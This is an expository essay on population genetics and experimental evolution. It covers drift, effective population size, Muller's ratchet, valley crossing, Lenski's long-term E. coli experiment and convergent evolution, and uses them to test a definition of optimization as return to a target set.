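Selection is ineffective when a mutation's advantage, s, is small compared with 1/N. For real species, biologists replace N with the effective population size, Nₑ, which is the size of an idealized population that would drift as much as the real one. Nₑ is usually much smaller than the actual population, since a few parents may produce most of the young and numbers occasionally crash. According to *Molecular Population Genetics*, the borderline is at Nₑs = 1, so the same mutation can be neutral in one species and under selection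 in another. *Escherichia coli* has an effective size of about 400 million and the house mouse about 100,000, according to *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*. An advantage of one in a million would be large enough for selection to act on in the bacterium, but drift would outweigh it in the mouse.

The headcount still matters, because every birth is a chance for a new mutation. *Protein evolution depends on multiple distinct population size parameters* gives a helpful mutation's chance of fixation as roughly 2s times the effective population size divided by the headcount, where s is the mutation's fitness advantage. If the effective size is a hundredth of the headcount, a mutation with a 1 percent advantage has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of fixing.

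### The share of time spent at the target

When mutations are very rare, each one fixes or dies out before the next arises. The population then nearly always consists of a single genotype and evolves by jumping from one genotype to a neighbouring one. Drift sometimes makes it jump to a less fit genotype.

In a population of 100, if one of two neighbouring genotypes is 1 percent fitter than the other, the table implies that a jump up is about 7.2 times as likely to succeed as a jump down. Over the long run, the population has to jump down as often as it jumps up, so if mutation is equally common in both directions, it must spend about 7.2 times as long at the fitter genotype. For any pair of genotypes, the formula gives this ratio as their relative fitness raised to the power 2(N − 1), which here is 1.01¹⁹⁸, or about 7.2.

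Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, derived the long-run share of time that a population spends at each genotype in a set. With equal mutation rates, this share is proportional to the genotype's fitness raised to a power set by the population size, N. The power is 2(N − 1) in the Wright–Fisher model, where the whole population reproduces at once. Haldane, Manhart and Morozov (2013), in *Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites*, note that it is N − 1 in the Moran model, where one organism is born and one dies at each step.

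Suppose that one genotype in 1,000 is 1 percent fitter than the rest, which are all equally fit. In a population of size N, each fit genotype gets a weight of 1.01 to the power 2(N − 1), and each of the others gets a weight of 1. A population of 100 spends 7.2/(7.2 + 999), or about 0.7 percent, of its time at the fit genotypes. That share rises to 5 percent for a population of 200, half for about 350, 95 percent for 500, and all but about two millionths for 1,000. In the Moran model, a population needs about 700 members to spend half its time there.

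Whether this landscape has a target therefore depends on the size of the population. A population of 1,000 organisms reaches the small set of fit genotypes and stays there. For a population of 100, that set is barely a target, since even a population without selection would be there 0.1 percent of the time.

Fit genotypes are often lost in small populations because so few of the possible genotypes are fit. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) describes a finite population as maximizing a mixture of fitness and entropy, where entropy reflects the number of genotypes of a given kind and is weighted by 1/Nₑ. In physics, temperature controls the equivalent trade-off between energy and entropy. A small population corresponds to a hot system, in which particles are often found away from the state of lowest energy.

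Sella and Hirsh also found that in the long run harmful mutations fix as often as helpful ones. Even a large population on a fitness peak never comes to rest, because it keeps slipping a little and climbing back. Flint's definition requires this return after each disturbance.

### Checking the assumptions

The formula requires the product of population size and mutation rate to be much less than one. Wilke and Drummond, in *Population genetics of translational robustness*, tested the formula by simulating the evolution of a gene, with 100 replicate populations at each setting. The results agreed well with the theory, apart from some discrepancies at the largest population size, where the product had reached one. Results at a few other settings also disagreed because the populations hadn't had time to settle.

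Haldane and colleagues add a factor for the time a doomed mutation takes to disappear, which makes the condition stricter. For a stretch of ten DNA letters in a population of 1,000, the mutation rate must be well below 1.4 in 100,000 per letter. Above that, several genotypes coexist, and at very high rates most organisms are fresh mutants on which selection has not yet acted.

Mutation must also be equally likely in both directions between any two genotypes. If it isn't, one multiplies each genotype's fitness term by the share of time the population would spend at that genotype without selection. Fitness and population size must stay constant too, and neither does for long in nature.

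Haldane and colleagues checked whether yeast meets this condition. At yeast's measured mutation rate, the effective population size can be at most about 27 million, and the estimate is about 10 million, so yeast narrowly qualifies. They then used the formula in reverse to infer the fitness of DNA binding sites for 12 yeast proteins from how common sites of each strength are in the genome. The inferred curves broadly had the shape that the physics of binding predicts. This is only an indirect test, because the curves were inferred from and fitted to the same data, but the method did not guarantee that shape.

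### The drift barrier

If selection cannot act on advantages smaller than about 1/Nₑ, it should stop improving a trait once the next improvement would give a smaller advantage than that. The geneticist Michael Lynch applied this idea, the drift-barrier hypothesis, to mutation rates. Organisms keep mutating even though mutations do more harm than good on average, and selection might therefore be expected to push the rate as low as chemistry allows.

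An allele that raises the mutation rate does little damage to its carriers. In a sexual species, most of the mutations it causes lie on other chromosomes and are soon separated from it. According to *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, Lynch therefore estimated the selection against such an allele as the reduction in fitness from the new mutations it causes in a single generation. Suppose an allele adds one harmful mutation per hundred offspring and each mutation reduces fitness by 1 percent. The selection against the allele is then one in 10,000, which is strong enough to remove it from a species with an effective size of a million but not from one with an effective size of 5,000.

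Mutation rates per DNA letter tend to be lower in species with larger effective population sizes, as expected. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* reports rates 100 to 1,000 times lower in single-celled organisms with complex cells, which have huge effective sizes, than in vertebrates, whose effective sizes are much smaller. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, also found an inverse relationship with effective size for gains and losses of DNA letters across 14 species. The fit is less clear within vertebrates. The Atlantic herring, which has a large population, has a rate of 2.0 mutations per billion letters per generation, against 3.5 in the cichlid fish of Lake Malawi. But *Moderate nucleotide diversity in the Atlantic herring* notes that the herring also lives in colder water, which may itself slow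 mutation.

The yeast study raises a harder problem, because observed mutation rates are far above the estimated drift barriers. *E. coli* has 8.3 harmful or potentially harmful mutations per 10,000 divisions, about 2,000 times its barrier. The rate is more than 3,000 times the barrier in baker's yeast and over 100 times the barrier in fruit flies. The estimates depend on uncertain parameters, but errors that large, in the same direction, in so many species seem unlikely. Population size may well influence where mutation rates settle, even if drift is not what stops them from falling further.

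Laboratory evolution suggests that mutation rates could go lower. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* describes populations of asexual microbes whose mutation rates rose and fell quickly. Some had lost a DNA repair system and could not regain it, yet they evolved lower rates, apparently by improving other systems. This drop in mutation rate looks like a return after a disturbance, although it came from new genetic changes rather than a reversal of the original ones.

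### Muller's ratchet and meltdown

Drift can also push an asexual population steadily away from a peak, as the geneticist Hermann Muller explained in 1964. In a small population, the organisms with the fewest harmful mutations may all fail to leave offspring by chance. Because the others pass on their whole genomes, only a rare reverse mutation can restore the lost class. Later the next-best class disappears too. Sex can stop this ratchet, since two parents with different harmful mutations can have a child with neither.

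John Haigh calculated in 1978 that the best class has about N·e^(−U/s) members, where N is the population size, U is the number of new harmful mutations per organism per generation and s is the fraction by which each mutation reduces fitness. If U is 0.1 and each mutation reduces fitness by 1 percent, a population of 10 million has about 450 organisms in the best class. A population of 10,000 has fewer than one on average, so the ratchet turns quickly. If each mutation reduces fitness by 2 percent, the smaller population has about 67. Mildly harmful mutations are more dangerous here than somewhat worse ones, because selection removes their carriers more slowly.

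The ratchet need not run forever. Each harmful mutation that fixes creates an opportunity for a helpful one to undo it, so the decline slows until gains and losses balance, as in Sella and Hirsh's distribution. But the population may go extinct first. Sella and Hirsh's model keeps population size constant, whereas in a real population low fitness can push births below deaths. As the population shrinks, drift strengthens and harmful mutations fix faster, which shrinks it further. Lynch and colleagues modelled this process, called mutational meltdown, in the early 1990s.

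Researchers have observed parts of the process in experiments. In 1990 the biologist Lin Chao grew 20 lineages of a virus that infects bacteria, starting each of 40 rounds of growth from a single virus particle, and their average fitness fell by about a fifth. In 2001 Clifford Zeyl and colleagues reported on 24 yeast populations with an effective size near 250, half of which had about a hundred times the normal mutation rate. Two populations died out over about 2,900 generations, both with the high mutation rate. The researchers then revived frozen samples of one of these populations. Descendants of a sample frozen after a sharp drop in fitness died out again every time, while descendants of a sample frozen before the drop did not.

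The yeast populations with the normal mutation rate showed no tendency to shrink, and their fitness rose on average. A population of 250 was evidently inside the basin at the normal mutation rate but, at least sometimes, outside it at the other rate.

### Drift across valleys

Drift can also carry a population off a low fitness peak and across a valley of less fit genotypes. Servajean, Alexandre and Bitbol (2024), in *Impact of complex spatial population structure on early and long-term adaptation*, explain that the wait for a harmful mutation to fix grows exponentially with population size multiplied by how much the mutation reduces fitness, so only small populations can cross this way.

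Large populations have another method, which biologists call tunnelling. The harmful mutation never fixes, but mutation keeps producing a few carriers, and one of them may acquire the second mutation that completes the crossing. Suppose the valley is 1 percent deep, the far peak is 1 percent higher than the near one, and each mutation occurs once in a hundred million births. Standard approximations then give these average waits:

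| Population size | Average wait, in generations |
|---|---|
| 100 | 500 million |
| 800 | 6 trillion |
| 1 million | 5 billion |
| 1 billion | 5 million |

The mid-sized population is stuck the longest because it is too large for the harmful mutation to fix and too small to have many carriers in which a second mutation could occur. A genome has many possible crossings, so the wait for the first of them would be shorter than the wait for a particular one.

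Wright thought that nature could combine the advantages of small and large populations. In his shifting balance theory, a species consists of many small local populations, or demes, with little migration between them. Drift carries one deme across a fitness valley, and selection then takes it up the higher peak. That deme sends out more migrants than its neighbours, which shifts them to the higher peak too.

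Jerry Coyne, Nick Barton and Michael Turelli argued in 1997 that the last step needs special conditions, that there was little evidence for the whole sequence in nature, and that ordinary selection in large populations could explain most adaptation. Their concern about migration applies to the earlier example with a rim at one third, where a deme full of allele A would have to send enough migrants into a neighbour full of a to raise A's frequency there above one third. Defenders of Wright replied that selection between demes works in the laboratory, for instance in flour beetles, but experimenters in those studies chose which colonies would breed.

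Servajean and colleagues modelled a simpler version, with demes of about 20 bacteria and rare migration. The demes lie in a line or around a central hub. When migration flows mostly outwards from the hub, helpful mutations are less likely to spread, yet in most landscapes the first peak the population reaches is higher on average. The chance of spreading falls most for weakly helpful mutations, so the mutations that do spread are more often large improvements, which tend to lead to higher peaks. The population also takes longer to reach a peak.

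Drift sometimes helps a population reach a higher fitness peak. In one landscape, the only uphill step from a certain genotype leads to the lower of two peaks. A very large population starting there always ends on the lower peak, but a small one sometimes takes a harmful step first, from which it can reach the higher one.

The advantage does not last, because with an extreme outward flow the long-run distribution is that of a single deme, however many demes there are. Fifty demes of 20 contain 1,000 organisms, but in the landscape where one genotype in 1,000 is 1 percent fitter, they would spend only about 0.15 percent of their time at the fitter genotypes. If migration were equal in all directions, they would be there nearly all the time. So whether a population has a target depends on how its members are spread out as well as on how many there are.

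### Extinction and the choice of a time span

Over unlimited time, the model behind these long-run shares has no separate basins, because drift eventually carries the population from any genotype to any other. The long-run distribution does not depend on the starting genotype, and the population eventually leaves every peak, though this may take trillions of generations. *Defining optimization* makes the general point that in a system that eventually spreads out over all its states, optimization can only be a temporary property of a trajectory.

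Chance can also drive a whole population extinct. Suppose that each of ten organisms has a 37 percent chance of leaving no young, independently of the others. The chance that none of them leaves any is then about one in 20,000 per generation. For a thousand organisms it is around 10⁻⁴³², though a population can also dwindle over many generations. In such models, extinction is certain eventually if the population cannot grow without limit. Mathematicians call extinction an absorbing state because a population that enters it never leaves.

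Strictly, then, extinction is the final attractor, since every starting state leads to it whatever disturbances occur. Flint could dismiss the universe's drift towards disorder because its target takes up nearly the whole basin, but he could not dismiss extinction on that ground, as it is a single state. Without a time limit, his definition would count every finite population as a system that optimizes for dying out.

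Mathematicians deal with extinction by studying only the populations that have not yet died out. If a thousand identical islands each have their own population of birds, some populations disappear, but after a while the survivors show a stable pattern of sizes and allele frequencies, even as fewer populations remain. Once this pattern, called a quasi-stationary distribution, has formed, the chance of extinction is the same in every generation. If that chance is one in a million, 99 percent of the populations survive another 10,000 generations, 37 percent survive another million, and about one in 22,000 survives another 10 million.

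The time limit T that Flint suggested for sealed systems in *The ground of optimization* also handles extinction. T has to be long enough for the population to reach its target and return after disturbances, but much shorter than the population is likely to survive. For some targets, no T meets both conditions.

An allele with a 1 percent advantage can spread well within the lifetime of most species, even if it takes 23,000 years, as in the earlier example. The long-run distribution of DNA sequences takes far longer to form, at least about as many generations as one DNA letter takes to mutate. Haldane and colleagues put this at about 5 billion generations for yeast, or 2 million years at eight generations a day, which is less than the 5 to 10 million years since its lineage last split. With a mutation rate of one in a hundred million and a 25-year generation, it would take 2.5 billion years.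 Animal species typically last a few million years, and no fitness landscape stays the same for billions of years.

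## Contingency in repeated evolution experiments

Mutation and drift can make two initially identical populations diverge genetically, even in identical surroundings. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, Gould argued that chance affected the whole history of life just as strongly. He expected any replay of that history to give a radically different result, and doubted that "anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again". The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who puts more weight on convergent evolution, expects a replay to resemble the actual history much more closely.

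Gould regretted that nobody could perform the experiment. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews many small-scale versions that biologists have since carried out, mostly with microbes.

### Two kinds of contingency

In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty found two claims in Gould's writing. One is that evolution is unpredictable, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes even in the same environment. The other is that the outcome depends on the lineage's history. For example, neither whales nor fish have legs, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still carry remnants of a pelvis.

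Beatty contrasts this dependence on history with a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip, so its position doesn't show where it started. If lineages share a broad basin of attraction, selection should likewise erase their histories. Gould thought selection could not do this.

Testing the two claims requires different experiments. If a biologist divides one population into twelve and lets them evolve separately, she learns whether random mutation and drift send them in different directions. She learns little about the size of the basin, because all twelve started at the same point in it. Even if they all reach the same outcome, populations that started elsewhere might not. To measure the basin, she has to start populations from different points.

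Gould's wording allows either design. In one place he wrote of replaying from an identical starting point, which Blount and colleagues call a parallel replay experiment. In another he wrote of slightly altering some early event, which they call a historical difference experiment. They think he mostly had altered starts in mind. In a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape: No Miracles Required*, Beatty argues that Gould meant identical ones, since he wanted to begin with all the animals of the Cambrian period still alive and see which survived.

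### Twelve populations from one strain

The longest parallel replay is the long-term evolution experiment, which the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Each population lives in a flask of broth containing a little glucose. Every day a researcher moves 1 percent of the culture into fresh broth, where it grows back a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples, which they can later revive and grow in the same flask as their descendants to see which of the two grows faster. A relative fitness of 1.7 means the descendants divide 1.7 times for each time the ancestors do.

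After 50,000 generations, the populations' average fitness was about 1.7 times that of their ancestor. According to The LTEE, the experiment's website, fitness has followed very similar but not identical paths across the populations. The bacteria in every population have also become larger. Small but lasting differences in fitness remained, which Lenski's group took as a sign that the populations were approaching fitness peaks of different heights.

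Blount and colleagues report that replicate populations with similar fitness in the environment where they evolved often perform quite differently in other environments. The twelve populations have repeatedly acquired mutations in the same few genes, such as *pykF*, but rarely the same mutation.

In a shorter experiment with yeast, the outcomes look less alike the more finely they are described. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, describes eight populations that grew for about 200 generations on very little sulfate. Fitness rose by at least 50 percent in all eight. The experimenters sequenced two clones from each population, and 15 of the 16 had extra copies of one gene, *SUL1*, whose protein brings sulfate into the cell. The other clone had mutations within *SUL1*. The number of copies ranged from two to 16, and the copied stretch of DNA began and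 ended in a different place each time. All eight populations reached the target if it is defined as better sulfate uptake, but hardly any two reached the same DNA sequence.

### One population in twelve

The broth in Lenski's experiment has always contained citrate as well as glucose, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. None of the twelve populations could do so for the first 30,000 generations. One could by generation 31,500, but none of the other eleven had gained this ability after more than 65,000. If the target state were "able to live on citrate in air", only one of the twelve populations would have reached it in that time.

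Either that population had happened to get an extremely rare mutation, which any of the others might get one day, or earlier changes had made the ability easier to evolve. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested this in 2008 by reviving frozen samples from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. None of 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor gained the ability, nor did any of 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations did evolve it again, as The Scientist's *Evolution loves history* also reports. Some mutation that made the change more likely had evidently arisen by about generation 20,000.

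The evolution of citrate use is the best-known laboratory case of an outcome that depends on history. However, even the later samples regained the ability in only a small minority of replays. The earlier mutations had made citrate use more likely, but still far from certain, so they did not move the population across a sharp boundary into a new basin of attraction.

The result also depends on the environment. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew *E. coli* in broth where citrate was the main food or nearly the only one. They obtained 46 independent strains that could use it, some in as few as 12 generations. Lenski's bacteria receive fresh glucose every day, which leaves much less time for selection to favour an inefficient new ability to use citrate. So the basin of attraction around citrate use may be small in Lenski's flasks and large in flasks with little other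 food.

### Starting from different places

In 1995 Michael Travisano, Judith Mongold, Albert Bennett and Lenski used the same twelve populations to study how historical differences affect evolution. They took one genotype from each population after 2,000 generations on glucose and used each genotype to found three new populations. These 36 populations then evolved for 1,000 generations on another sugar, maltose.

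The design separates three influences on the outcome:

- Adaptation is the change in the average of all 36 populations.
- Chance accounts for differences between the three populations that share a founder.
- History accounts for differences between the twelve groups, beyond what chance would produce.

The founders differed widely in how well they grew on maltose, because adapting to glucose had changed that ability haphazardly. After 1,000 generations selection had removed most of these differences in fitness, and adaptation mattered far more than chance or history. Cell size, which affects fitness less, still depended considerably on chance and history.

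The twelve founders, however, shared a common ancestor only 2,000 generations earlier, so the experiment tested a small region around one starting point. Orgogozo describes a wider test, in which populations of the fly *Drosophila subobscura* from three latitudes evolved the same body size, fecundity and resistance to starvation after only 22 generations in the laboratory. Unlike the bacteria, the flies began with plenty of genetic variation, so they didn't have to wait for new mutations.

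In 2022 Minako Izutsu and Lenski put 72 populations of *E. coli* into a new environment, founding some from a single clone and others from mixtures of bacteria from the long-term experiment. The initial variation affected the early generations, but the groups did not differ in fitness after 500 or 2,000 generations, since by then new mutations had made up for the early differences.

### Heat first, then cold

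A more recent experiment found less convergence. Earlier work had produced 115 populations of *E. coli* by growing a single strain at 42.2 °C, near the upper limit for the species. Over 2,000 generations, the populations became about 42 percent fitter at that temperature, mostly through mutations in one of two genes, *rpoB* or *rho*, which both affect how a cell copies DNA into RNA.

In *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress*, Batarseh, Batarseh and colleagues (2023) chose five founders with each kind of mutation and moved them to 19 °C, near the lower limit. They grew six populations from each founder for 1,000 generations, along with twelve from the original strain. Seven of the 72 populations died out, and four of those seven descended from the same founder.

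The survivors were on average 8 percent fitter in the cold than their own founders. But compared with the original strain, the descendants of *rho* founders were 6.4 percent fitter and those of *rpoB* founders only 1 percent. The type of founder explained 10 percent of the variation in final fitness. The individual founder explained a further 23 percent, although this effect was not statistically significant in that analysis.

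The gaps in fitness between these populations didn't narrow during the cold phase, as they should have if selection were pulling them all towards the same level. Relative to the original strain, the ten founders' fitness ranged from about 0.90 to 1.03 before the cold phase, and the averages of their descendants ranged from 0.96 to 1.11 afterwards. Nearly all had improved. Part of the remaining spread is measurement error, and Batarseh and colleagues say that 1,000 generations may have been too few for the populations to converge.

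The populations were much less similar genetically. On average, two populations whose founders had the same kind of heat mutation shared 18 percent of the genes in which new mutations had fixed. When the founders had different kinds, the populations shared 6 percent. The first adaptation had influenced which mutations were useful later, which fits Gould's view that evolution depends on history, but even populations with similar founders mostly fixed mutations in different genes.

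Not every two-phase experiment gives this result. Batarseh and colleagues summarize one, reported in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, in which 16 populations of *E. coli* spent 1,000 generations in four different chemical environments and then 1,000 in a single new one. Fitness at the end depended on the earlier environment, but the new mutations did not. In a similar experiment with yeast, the founders accounted for about half the variation in the fitness outcome, mostly because the less fit ones improved faster. Again, the founder had no detectable influence on which genes mutated. By contrast, *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports that history affected the genes of viruses but not their traits.

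These findings are easier to reconcile if one asks separately how much the end states differ and why. Populations can differ widely in their genes because each had different mutations by chance, even when the founder has no influence. Fitness can depend on the founder even though all the populations remain within a few percent of each other. Across these experiments, end states usually agree more in fitness than in genes, but fitness still depends on history. Smith, Smith and colleagues, in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, found that both the distant and the recent past of bacterial populations affect their fitness.

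### How far apart the starts are

Blount and colleagues conclude that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives and less so as lineages diverge. *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* tests this directly. The experimenters reconstructed several ancestors of a family of proteins that help control cell death, some separated by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. They then repeatedly selected each ancestor for the same change in binding partners.

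The proteins acquired the required binding, but through different mutations. Chance caused part of the variation, since several sets of mutations could produce the binding at any point. The longer two ancestors had been evolving apart, the fewer mutations their descendants shared, and the most distant ones shared almost none, because changes that had accumulated in the meantime had altered which mutations would work.

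So the basin of a function can include very distant starting points, while the basin of any one sequence includes only its close neighbours. Similarly, most of the simulated populations on the measured fitness landscapes reached one of the high *folA* peaks, but few reached any particular one. Here, however, the starting points are proteins that probably existed in real organisms, which makes them much more plausible than random sequences.

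### Stick insects in California

Laboratory populations live in unusually simple conditions. *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild* (Nosil, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) reports on ten wild populations of the stick insect *Timema cristinae*, each followed for at least a decade, in a data set that covers 30 years and 48,349 insects. The insects produce one generation a year, and the populations are far enough apart that few insects move between them. Some are plain green, which hides them on the broad leaves of one shrub, and others have a white stripe, which hides them on the needle-like leaves of another.

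In all ten populations, when striped insects became more common one year, they tended to become rarer the next. This is probably because birds learn to look for whichever form is common, so the rare form survives better. On average, when the share of striped insects was ten percentage points above its balance point, it fell by about five points by the next year. The balance point varied from place to place, and the proportions of the two shrubs explained 93 percent of that variation.

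Flint's definition requires this kind of return after disturbance, but the counts alone would be weak evidence for it. If biologists happened to catch too many striped insects one year, they would probably catch fewer the next, and the population would seem to have bounced back. Nosil and colleagues therefore placed insects on experimental bushes, varying the share of striped ones from 5 to 95 percent. The more common the striped insects were, the lower their survival relative to green ones. The results implied that the population on the needle-leaved shrub would balance at 75 percent striped, close to the 70 percent average in the wild.

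None of the populations settled, however, and their swings did not shrink over the years. The swings were 1.3 to 2.7 times as large as selection and drift together would produce, so something else must keep disturbing the insects, perhaps the weather, changes in the predators or a few migrants. Because a population closes about 48 percent of the gap to its balance each year, its typical distance from that balance under repeated random disturbances would be only about 1.2 times the size of a typical disturbance.

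This repeatability comes from variation that the insects already had. Evolution looks less repeatable over millions of years. A related species, *Timema podura*, lives on the same two kinds of shrub and is also camouflaged on the needle-leaved one, but by a grey or brown body instead of a stripe. In an experiment with *T. cristinae*, striped insects survived better on that shrub than dark ones, so the stripe may be the better solution. *T. podura* lacks at least one of the large DNA rearrangements that go with the stripe. Nosil and colleagues suggest that the necessary mutations never became established in *T. podura*, though the two species also live in different habitats, where different colours might be best.

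### Fitness without a ceiling

If the populations in Lenski's flasks are climbing towards a fitness peak, their gains should shrink to nothing as they approach it. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves for the first 50,000 generations. One levels off at a maximum. The other is a power law, in which relative fitness after t generations is

w = (1 + bt)ᵃ.

Both curves slow down, but the power law has no upper limit. It fitted the data better, and when the researchers fitted it to the early generations alone, it accurately predicted fitness in later generations. With their estimates of a = 0.095 and b = 0.00515, fitness is about 1.7 after 50,000 generations. At later times, each doubling of the number of generations multiplies fitness by about 1.07. After 2.5 billion generations, or roughly a million years in the laboratory, fitness would reach about 4.7.

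No cell can divide infinitely fast, so the curve must fail eventually, but that could be very far off. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) shows that many models produce a slowing curve like this one, including some in which mutations do not affect each other. We therefore can't infer from the curve's shape what the landscape is like, including whether there is a peak ahead.

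In a 2024 study, Alejandro Couce and colleagues inserted extra DNA into nearly every gene of the ancestor and of its descendants, one gene at a time, and measured the effect on fitness. As the populations evolved, the share of harmful insertions hardly changed, but helpful ones became much rarer and less beneficial. The genes in which an insertion helped also changed quickly, so a population's past affects which mutations can help it next, even when its fitness follows a predictable curve.

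A rising curve causes the same problem for Flint's definition as the traveller who always wants to go faster. Flint's essay borrows an example from Filan about a man's bank balance. The man's liver keeps him alive and able to earn, but nobody would say that it is optimizing his bank balance. The man himself may be trying to increase it. If he only wants more money, he has no fixed target set, like the traveller. If he wants at least a million, he has a target set, and once he reaches it he stays in it as long as his balance doesn't fall below a million.

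Biologists can set a fitness threshold for bacteria in the same way. Under the power law, the average population passes a fitness of 1.5 after about 14,000 generations, 2 after about 290,000 and 3 after about 20 million, which would take more than 8,000 years. Each threshold defines a target set that someone could name in advance, and the time limit determines which of them the populations reach. But the bacteria's behaviour gives no reason to choose 1.5 over 1.4 or 1.6, because the populations don't slow down especially at any of these levels and their genes keep changing afterwards. A threshold can therefore satisfy Flint's definition even if the population doesn't stop there.

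If a thief took half of the man's savings, we would expect him to build them up again, though probably not with the same banknotes. In 2000 Francisco Moore, Daniel Rozen and Lenski tested whether the fitness of *E. coli* recovers in a similar way. They gave 14 strains one or two harmful mutations each and let them evolve for 200 generations. Most of the strains gained more fitness than undamaged bacteria did over the same period, and the worst damaged tended to recover most. The strains still carried the original harmful mutations, but had made up for them with changes elsewhere in their DNA.

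## Convergent evolution as a sign of attraction

Laboratory populations start out similar, and even the longest-running have evolved for only a few decades. Wild lineages have had hundreds of millions of years and far more varied starting points, yet many have ended up alike. Conway Morris focused on these similarities in his 2003 book *Life's Solution*. In *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* (2026), Tobler, Greenway and Kelley say he compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along an easy path to the ocean.

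Conway Morris also attributed the likenesses to the Earth having a finite set of niches, or ways of making a living, whose problems have a finite number of engineering solutions. The drop of water reaches the ocean because something pulls it there, whereas a shortage of workable designs would make lineages look alike even without a pull.

### Sixty-one origins, five crabs and six lizards

The best-counted case is C4 photosynthesis. Plants capture carbon dioxide with an enzyme, Rubisco, that sometimes picks up oxygen instead, especially in the heat. C4 plants concentrate carbon dioxide around their Rubisco, usually by dividing the work between two kinds of leaf cell, and this makes them more efficient in warm, dry places. Although the change requires a different leaf anatomy and new uses for many genes, C4 has evolved at least 61 times, according to counts cited in *Convergence and parallelism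 in the evolution of plant metabolism* (Scossa, Bulut and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives at least 66 origins for Crassulacean acid metabolism, in which plants save water by taking in carbon dioxide at night and storing it until daylight.

C4 lineages use different enzymes, chemical pathways and cell arrangements. They share only the function of concentrating carbon dioxide, so the target, if there is one, would be that function.

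Crabs are a more popular example. A crab has a wide, flat body with its abdomen folded underneath, while a lobster has a long body and a tail that sticks out behind. In *How to become a crab*, Wolfe, Luque and Bracken-Grissom (2021) count at least five origins of the crab form, one or two among the true crabs and at least three among the false crabs, a related group that includes hermit crabs. One false crab, *Lomis hirta* of southern Australia, looks so much like other crabs that zoologists classified it first with the porcelain crabs and later with the king crabs. Its closest relatives now appear to be squat lobsters, which don't look like crabs.

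Wolfe and colleagues also count at least seven losses of the crab form. In Krakovna and Kumar's terms, the lineages that lost it achieved the target without fixing it. There are more than 7,000 species of true crab, and each crab-like lineage has had a chance to lose the form, so seven losses against five gains doesn't mean that it is easier to lose than to gain.

The third case is the *Anolis* lizards, or anoles, of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. Biologists sort many of them into six types called ecomorphs, which *Patterns, Mechanisms and Genetics of Speciation in Reptiles and Amphibians* lists as crown-giant, trunk-crown, trunk, trunk-ground, grass-bush and twig. Each type has a build that matches where it lives. Trunk-ground anoles, for example, have long legs and run fast, whereas twig anoles have short legs and creep along narrow branches.

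Of the 24 possible combinations of type and island, 21 exist. Jamaica has no grass-bush or trunk anoles and Puerto Rico has no trunk anoles, according to *Replaying The Tape Of Life* (2013), a post by the biologist Jonathan Losos on the blog Anole Annals. Some anoles, such as a Cuban group that eats snails and looks like chameleons, have no counterpart on another island.

### Fish in poisonous springs

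Tobler, Greenway and Kelley measured convergence between pairs of lineages. Ten lineages of small livebearing fish, whose family tree spans more than 40 million years, have separately colonized springs rich in hydrogen sulfide, a gas that is toxic to most animals even in tiny amounts. The researchers compared gene activity in the gills of these fish with that of ten related lineages from ordinary water. For each of the 45 pairs of spring lineages, they counted how many of 11,390 genes had shifted in activity in both.

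The counts ranged from 0 to 412. Pairs from springs with similar water and climate shared more shifts, while closely related pairs shared no more than distant ones. The genes that shifted most consistently, in up to 38 of the 45 pairs, included several involved in breaking down hydrogen sulfide. The seven springs differed in temperature, acidity and the amount of poison, so a biologist who treated them as the same kind of habitat might have attributed the differences between the fish to chance. Under Flint's definition, each spring may have its own target.

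The researchers caught these fish in the wild, so some of the shared gene activity could be each fish's own response to the poison rather than evolution. Experiments on one of the species suggest that this response plays a minor role. The similarity is also weaker at the level of DNA, where three species that live in the same spring and have similar gene activity show little sign of convergence.

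### Counting the lineages that never arrived

Convergence is easier to notice than its absence. Orgogozo observes that biologists tend to pick striking cases first and look for a shared environment afterwards. White fur and feathers in snowy places look like an obvious adaptation for camouflage, yet the snow flea, a tiny insect-like animal that walks on snow, is black. It may need the sun's warmth and have few predators there, but biologists only look for that explanation because someone noticed the exception.

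Estimating the size of a basin of attraction requires knowing what share of starting points lead to the target, but lists of convergent traits include only the lineages that reached it. About 3 percent of flowering plants use C4 photosynthesis, according to *De novo transcriptome assemblies of C3 and C4 non-model grass species*. Many of the others live in cool or shady places where C4 would help them little, so they don't count as failures. The relevant comparison would be with lineages that spent millions of years in hot, open country without evolving C4, which the count of 61 origins leaves out.

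Some traits also seem to have evolved only once. Scossa and colleagues give the examples of the ABC genes, which control flower development, and complex plant chemicals such as paclitaxel, a cancer drug that only a few plants make. Crabs provide another example, even though their body shape seems to attract lineages. *Evolution of sideways locomotion in crabs* compares 50 living species and traces sideways walking in true crabs to a single origin, followed by several returns to walking forwards.

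The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij replied to this kind of argument in 2006. He found that the innovations people call unique tend to be much older than those known to have evolved repeatedly, as we would expect if evidence of other origins had disappeared. If a trait arose ten times half a billion years ago and each lineage had a one in ten chance of leaving living descendants, we would expect to find one origin today. Species that already have a trait may also prevent it from evolving again, because a newcomer that does something badly can't compete with established species that do it well.

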